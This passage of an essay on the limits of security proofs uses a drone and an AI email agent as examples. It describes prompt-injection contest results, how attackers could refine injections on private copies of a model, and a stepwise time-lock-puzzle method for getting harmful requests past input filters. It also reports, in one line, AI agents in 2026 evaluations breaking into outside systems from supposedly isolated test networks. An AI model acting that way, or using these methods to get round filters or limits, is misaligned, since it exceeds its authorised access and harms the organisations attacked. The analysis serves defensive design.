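| 3 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 11.4% | 4.7% |

Here the attackers did better than predicted, the opposite of Anthropic's result for 100 attempts. But the table is only weak evidence that they learned from their attempts, because just three attacks succeeded in the first round. The true success rate for that round could be as high as 0.9%, and at that rate attackers would win about 13% of contests within 15 rounds even if their attempts were independent.

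Better evidence comes from a separate experiment on three of the scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but could not see this history won none. The attempts in a real campaign are therefore unlikely to be independent, and a designer who measures $p$ with attackers who cannot learn from earlier attempts will underestimate it.

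The number of rounds is only one part of the attacker's budget. With 15 rounds each, Opus won 53 of 315 contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran with one small model on both sides, the attackers' success rates differed by 23 percentage points depending on the software that participants had written around the model. A budget of "15 attempts" therefore omits most of what determined these results unless it also describes the attacker's model and software.

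The defender's memory also affects the attacker's success rate. On three scenarios, an Opus attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. An email agent that handles every message in a new session lacks this advantage, so the adversary model should state whether the attacker can retry against a defender that can't see earlier attempts.

Even the success rates involve some judgement. Jain and colleagues scored the contests with a program, but the program ignored some protected text when it appeared inside a refusal. A stricter rule that counted this text raised the attackers' wins from 108 to 152, or 16% of contests.

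For the email agent, the biggest gap is between the 15 rounds tested and 1,000 messages. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs. The data don't show whether it would level off at 20% or keep rising, and the two sets of figures above give reason not to extend the curve with a formula.

The limit of 1,000 messages may not restrict the attacker's search. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 contests that the attacker won and sent each sequence to the same model again. The sequences worked 67% of the time. An attacker can therefore rent the model that the email agent uses, try a million messages in private and send the user only the ones that worked. The attacker may not need to know which model that is, because some sequences also work on other models. Only 12% of attempts on a different model succeeded overall, but sequences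 that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. A budget for the email agent should state how many attempts the attacker can make on copies of the agent, as well as how many messages reach the real one.

### When expertise gets cheap

Ratings of effort go out of date. itemis notes that attacks almost always become easier as people publish tools and methods, and that ISO/SAE 21434 therefore requires engineers to keep checking their ratings. Common Criteria warns that once somebody distributes an effective tool, others need little expertise to use it. It still counts the use of hundreds of networked PCs as specialised equipment, although that much computing power is now easy to rent for a few hours.

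AI systems may be the most general tool of this kind so far. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In 2026, AI systems completed the attack from start to finish.

Suppose an evaluator had rated this attack for a human expert. Twenty hours, or two and a half working days, is worth 1 point, and the expertise is worth 6. If the attacker needs only public information, standard equipment and an internet connection, the total is 7, which is rated Basic. If a layman can now start an AI system and leave it to work, the 6 points for expertise disappear, but the attack is still Basic. The scale barely reflects the change because it measures the effort behind one attack, not how many people could make it. A company that relied on such experts being rare has lost that protection,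 although its rating is the same.

The rating also depends on who can obtain the AI system. Common Criteria treats equipment as bespoke, which adds 7 points, if its distribution is controlled. A model that its developer offers only to selected customers arguably qualifies, so the attack's total would rise from 7 points with a human expert to 8 with the restricted model. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the equipment becomes standard and the total falls to 1. A rating that relies on restricted access should therefore give the date by which the evaluator expects the restriction to end.

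RAND's categories also become harder to interpret when attackers use AI models. Someone with enough money can run 1,000 copies of a model for a year, but the copies aren't equivalent to 1,000 specialists if they all make the same mistakes. The limits on money are easier to apply than the numbers of people, but the amount of work $10,000 buys changes whenever a better or cheaper model comes out.

The institute's result comes from a simulation of a computer network, and it doesn't show that an AI system could help anyone spoof a drone's sensors. But the manufacturer can work out what would happen if one did. Suppose it cut the time for the three attacks on the drone to a week, two weeks and a month, and allowed a layman to do the first and a proficient person the other two:

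| Factor | Satellite receiver | Both receivers | Both receivers and the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 9 (Basic) | 13 (Enhanced-Basic) | 18 (Moderate) |

An attacker with High potential could now corrupt three sensors. The proof for two corrupted sensors would still be correct, but it would no longer cover the attacker the manufacturer had in mind. The manufacturer would need at least seven sensors to outvote three corrupted ones, and would have to rate an attack on four.

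Even if AI reduced the points for time and expertise to zero, the three-sensor attack would still score 11 points for equipment and the need to be near the drone. Attacking the email agent requires neither special equipment nor physical access, so nearly all the difficulty lies in time and expertise, and AI can reduce both.

Limits that the system enforces stay accurate for longer than estimates of what attackers can do. An AI system gets only 60 guesses an hour at the terminal with the access code, just as a person does, however capable it is. The email agent could similarly be limited to reading ten messages a day from unknown senders, so that 1,000 messages would take 100 days. An attacker could still practise on a copy of the agent, or use up the daily allowance so that messages from genuine strangers go unread. But the designer could check the limit in the agent's code instead of guessing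 how skilled the sender is.

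## What if the attacker does something the model left out?

A security proof covers only the attackers in its adversary model. The drone's proof assumes that attackers corrupt at most two sensors, and the fence theorem for email agents assumes that attackers can't see how long the agent takes to act. If such an assumption is false, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

### A secret that leaked through timing

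Proofs in cryptography usually cover the messages that a program sends and receives. An attacker may also learn from side channels, such as how long the program takes, how much power it uses or which error message it returns. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a side channel in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

In older versions of TLS, the sender added a tag to each message, then some padding to reach a standard length, and encrypted the result. Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that tagging and then encrypting in this way was secure, but his proof left out the padding. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues published an attack that used it:

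1. The attacker intercepts an encrypted message and changes one byte, which changes one byte of the decrypted text in a predictable way.
2. The recipient decrypts the altered message and rejects it. If the padding looks wrong, the rejection comes at once. If the padding happens to look right, the recipient checks the tag first and takes slightly longer.
3. The attacker tries up to 256 different changes. A slow rejection shows which change made the padding look right, and the attacker can work out the original byte from it.

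A 16-byte secret has $2^{128}$ possible values, far too many to guess, but this attack needed only about 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. Each failure ended the connection, so the attack worked only on secrets that the victim sent repeatedly, such as an email password.

In 2006, TLS 1.1 made the recipient check the tag even when the padding was wrong. This removed most of the time difference, and the rest seemed too small to exploit. In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure, assuming that attackers couldn't find out why a recipient had rejected a message. Two years later, Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan broke that version by measuring the remaining time difference.

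Both proofs were correct for a recipient that leaks nothing, and the assumption that later failed was explicit in the second. Cryptographers have tried to include leaks in the adversary model by assuming, for example, that the attacker learns at most half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless, because nobody can guarantee such a limit for a real device and the extra complexity creates more places to attack. They recommend dealing with each side channel separately, though a defense against one can expose another. For example, dummy steps that hide a secret from an attacker who times the computation can reveal it to one who deliberately causes errors, because an error in a dummy step doesn't change the result.

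### A false signal among several sensors

Driverless cars combine satellite positions with data from other sensors, and many people expected this to protect them from spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this in *Drift with Devil* (2020), using software from Baidu Apollo, which runs a self-driving taxi service in China. The software combines data from a satellite receiver, a laser scanner and motion sensors.

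The software uses a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by how certain it is. In one dimension, let $P$ be the variance of the current estimate and $R$ the variance of a new reading. If the reading differs from the estimate by $d$, the filter moves the estimate by

$$\frac{P}{P+R}\,d, \quad\text{provided that}\quad \frac{d^2}{P+R} \le 3.841.$$

It treats larger differences as errors and may ignore them. A simplified example shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the satellite receiver and the laser scanner each have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The attacker sends the largest false satellite reading that passes the test, and then a correct laser reading arrives:

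| | Filter confident | Filter uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate before the attack | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Largest false reading that passes | 14 cm | 40 cm |
| Resulting error in the estimate | 7 cm | 38 cm |
| Largest difference from the laser reading that now passes | 12 cm | 14 cm |
| Correct laser reading | Accepted, and reduces the error | Rejected |

In the second case, the filter assigns high confidence to a false position, so it discards data from the sensor that could have corrected it. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over and found that the error then grows exponentially.

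An attacker cannot always take over the car's position estimate. On one recorded drive, 71% of even the most effective attacks moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, but leaving the road takes more than 90. However, the attacker can follow the car, send slightly false signals until its reaction reveals a vulnerable period, and then increase the error quickly. With two minutes per attack and the best settings for each of six recorded drives, this forced the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. An attacker doesn't know the best settings beforehand, but settings found in advance, in up to half a day, forced the car off the road 84.2% of the time and into the opposite lane 80.7% of the time.

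Engineers designed the filter for accuracy, and its ability to withstand one corrupted sensor was an informal belief that nobody had proved. A median doesn't discard sensors in this way, but the drone's proof has a related weakness, because it assumes that honest sensors are never wrong by more than 1 metre. Suppose each of the three honest sensors exceeds this limit 1% of the time, independently. At least one of them is then wrong by more than 1 metre about 3% of the time, or about 18 seconds in a ten-minute flight. An attacker who controls the other two sensors can wait for those seconds and make the computer adopt the honest sensor's error, however large it is.

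Isolation can also fail. In several evaluations of AI agents in 2026, the agents broke into outside organisations' systems from test networks that the evaluators had assumed were isolated.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on every Bluetooth implementation, according to Koblitz and Menezes.

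The displayed number depended only on the first coordinate of each point. An attacker between the devices could therefore replace both second coordinates with zero, and the displays would still match. In many implementations, a device then calculated a key of zero if its secret random number was even. Both numbers are even 25% of the time, in which case the attacker knows the key. Lindell had modeled the displayed number as depending on both coordinates of each point, so he had proved the security of a slightly different protocol.

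Other proofs contain mistakes. Koblitz and Menezes list ten faulty proofs for important types of protocol, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. One error went unnoticed for seven years. In another case, researchers found practical attacks in 2018 on OCB2, an encryption scheme that appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009.

A loose reduction can also make a correct proof useless. One generator of random-looking bits repeatedly squares a number modulo $N$, and an asymptotic theorem implies that about $\log_2 \log_2 N$ bits per squaring are safe to use. For a 768-bit $N$ this comes to 9 bits, which some people took as a recommendation. Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into one of the concrete theorems behind the asymptotic one and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers whose computing time was less than a large negative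 number.

Some cryptographers reacted angrily to earlier versions of this critique. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called its claims "utterly wrong" and said they rested on philosophical mistakes. When the *Journal of Cryptology* printed one of the critical papers, its *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some researchers thought it didn't belong there. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson conceded that proofs provide less assurance in practice than they appear to, but pointed out that no science offers absolute guarantees.

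The designers of DFC, a cipher that NIST considered as a new encryption standard in the 1990s, gave a more practical answer. Their proof covered some kinds of attack, and other researchers attacked weakened versions of the cipher in ways the proof didn't cover. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the designers replied that a cipher should look secure by ordinary standards even without the component the proof is about, and that the proof then adds a level of security.

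Koblitz and Menezes also want to keep proofs. They say proofs make designers more precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others. Their examples show that experts publish faulty proofs, but not how often, because they don't count the proofs that held up. They also don't compare proven designs with unproven ones.

Machine-checked proofs, like those for seL4 and Dongol's fence theorem, should remove most mistakes in the reasoning, but they don't prevent mistakes in the definitions. The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) describes a researcher who wanted to prove that an operating system had no leaks. The blogger showed him that every possible function satisfied his formula for this, so proving it would have established nothing about the system. The source-authorization rule of Siu and colleagues has a milder form of this fault, since any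 action that passes their other tests also satisfies it. A designer can catch such errors early by checking that an obviously insecure system fails the definition.

### Which claims could experience refute?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one common kind of security advice can never be proved wrong. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and $X$ the set of systems with some protective measure, such as long passwords. People make two different claims about the measure:

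- **It is sufficient for security**, or $X \subseteq Y$. A single break-in at a system with long passwords refutes this.
- **It is necessary for security**, or $Y \subseteq X$. To refute this, somebody would have to find a system with short passwords that will never suffer a bad outcome. Nobody can observe that, because the break-in might come tomorrow.

Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the advice against weak passwords. A prediction with a deadline, such as "somebody will guess this password within a year", could be proved false, but security advice rarely includes one. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add security measures, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one.

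Herley's argument doesn't affect the 3-metre claim, because that is a claim of sufficiency, which a single successful attack would refute. If the claim allows a probability of failure ε, refuting it takes an attack success rate clearly above ε. Herley says explicitly that his argument doesn't affect conditional security proofs.

When choosing an adversary model, it matters whether evidence could refute its assumptions. A single attacker who corrupts three sensors would refute the assumption that attackers can't, but no number of failed attempts would refute the assumption that they can, because perhaps nobody good enough has tried. If the manufacturer adopts the second assumption and fits seven sensors, no record of safe flights will prove that five would have been enough. An assumption of the same kind, that the language model obeys any text it reads, may be why FIDES fails to complete some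 tasks.

A conditional claim can also be impossible to refute if its limits are vague. If a factory is called "secure against attackers with moderate resources", its owner can respond to any break-in by saying that the attacker had more than moderate resources. The owner can't use that excuse if the limit is a specific number, such as two sensors, that the manufacturer published before the attack.

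In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) argue that a proof can establish what follows from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether a real system satisfies them. They therefore object to the phrase "provable security", which suggests that mathematics alone can guarantee real-world safety. They want researchers to state what result would prove them wrong and then look for it.

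One of their examples is the rule that people must change their passwords regularly, which assumes that an old password doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Equivalent tests for the drone would be to fly it past surveyed landmarks to see whether its sensors ever err by more than 1 metre, or to pay experts to try to corrupt three of the sensors.

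### Harm that a filter can't recognise

The designer may be unable to define the property for open-ended tasks, as Villa and colleagues found when they looked for a program that recognises a good answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that even when harm is defined, detecting it may take too much computation.

Their main result is about filters that check prompts before a language model reads them. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard construction, the solver starts with a number and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder modulo $N$ each time. The puzzle's creator knows the two primes whose product is $N$ and can take a shortcut. With $N = 77 = 7 \times 11$, a starting number of 2 and $t = 10$, the solver has to calculate 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4,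 16. The creator divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. With a large $N$, $t$ can be in the billions and the creator still finishes almost at once.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

1. The attacker starts with a program that writes harmless prompts and chooses its words partly at random.
2. The attacker locks the harmful request in a puzzle and uses the puzzle's digits in place of the random numbers. The resulting prompt looks like any other harmless one.
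3. The language model works out the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and obeys the request.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, and until somebody solves it the prompt is indistinguishable from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, that the filter is much faster than the model, that there are very many harmless prompts, and that the language model is built to carry out step 3. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but say that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. They also prove versions in which the filter can be slower than the model, but these require the attacker and the model to share a secret key, or the model to have a public key that the attacker uses.

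A second theorem, which Villa and colleagues discuss, concerns output filters and involves a malicious model that passes for an honest one. It holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. An imaginary oracle defines what counts as harm, and nobody may consult it. The oracle, like the model, can be chosen to suit the proof, which makes the result much easier to obtain. As Ball and colleagues note, filtering output is trivial whenever harm is easy to recognise.

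They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they don't show how often a filter fails on the models people use.

A hidden instruction can't interfere with the email agent's address check, because that check doesn't depend on what a message means. But preventing false summaries as well requires judging the text, and no existing method for doing that comes with a useful guarantee.

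### Fixing one flaw or a whole class

Patching has advantages that proofs lack. A company that discovers a malicious email can block copies of it within the hour, without first defining what its agent should never do. Patches can also deal with events that no model included, and they were the only protection TLS users got against such an event in 2006.

That patch fixed one instance of the flaw. It made one time difference smaller but kept the design in which the recipient has to process padding before it can check the tag. In 2018, TLS 1.3 removed the whole class of padding attacks by requiring a different way of encrypting. Similarly, blocking a known injection protects the email agent from that one attack, while taking away its sending tool once it has read a stranger's message stops the whole class of injections that rely on the agent sending something afterwards.

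A fix for a class of attacks works only if the designer understands the class. Herley and van Oorschot recall that defenders used to think they could prevent malicious programs from running by stopping attackers from inserting code. Then researchers built malicious programs entirely out of fragments of the legitimate code already there. This is also why Herley and van Oorschot value papers that reveal a new kind of attack more than papers that report another bug.

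A designer who trusts a proof too much may remove a useful check. Krawczyk based one of his key-agreement protocols on an older one and left out a check that his proof didn't seem to need. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the older protocol's designers had added the check to stop a known attack, and the same attack worked on some versions of the new protocol. Checks that add little work are therefore often worth keeping even when no proof requires them, although each one makes the system a little more complicated and, as Herley would point out, nobody will ever be able to show that it is unnecessary.

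### Which assumption failed?

Herley and van Oorschot say that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". If a system with a correct proof fails, at least one assumption on a short list must be false, so the engineers know which assumptions to check.

This worked well for CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his testing tool had found in C compilers, including CompCert. *The HACMS program*, a paper about the military research programme that funded the hacked-helicopter test, explains that CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. CompCert's developers have since fixed the front end and extended the proof to it. The tool found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's,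 which the proof covered. The tests were random inputs and not attacks, but they show how a proof can narrow the search for faults.

The drone and the email agent have their own lists, and some of the assumptions are much easier to check in advance than others:

| Assumption | How somebody could find out that it is false | Likely before any harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sensors are never wrong by more than 1 metre | Compare them with surveyed positions in all kinds of weather | Yes |
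| The sending function refuses unapproved addresses | Read its code or prove it correct | Yes |
| Attackers can't corrupt three sensors | Pay experts to try | Only if the experts think of the right method |
| Attackers can't learn anything from the agent's timing | Measure its timing with different mailboxes | Only if somebody thinks of measuring it |

The last two assumptions depend on what attackers can think of, so engineers may discover only after an attack that one of them was wrong. Even then, they may misread the evidence. If three corrupted sensors agree, the two uncorrupted ones will look faulty in the flight log, and an engineer might replace them.

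The drone's owner will at least notice that it is missing. But if an attacker reads a mailbox through a side channel, every message stays in place, and the user may never learn that an assumption has failed.
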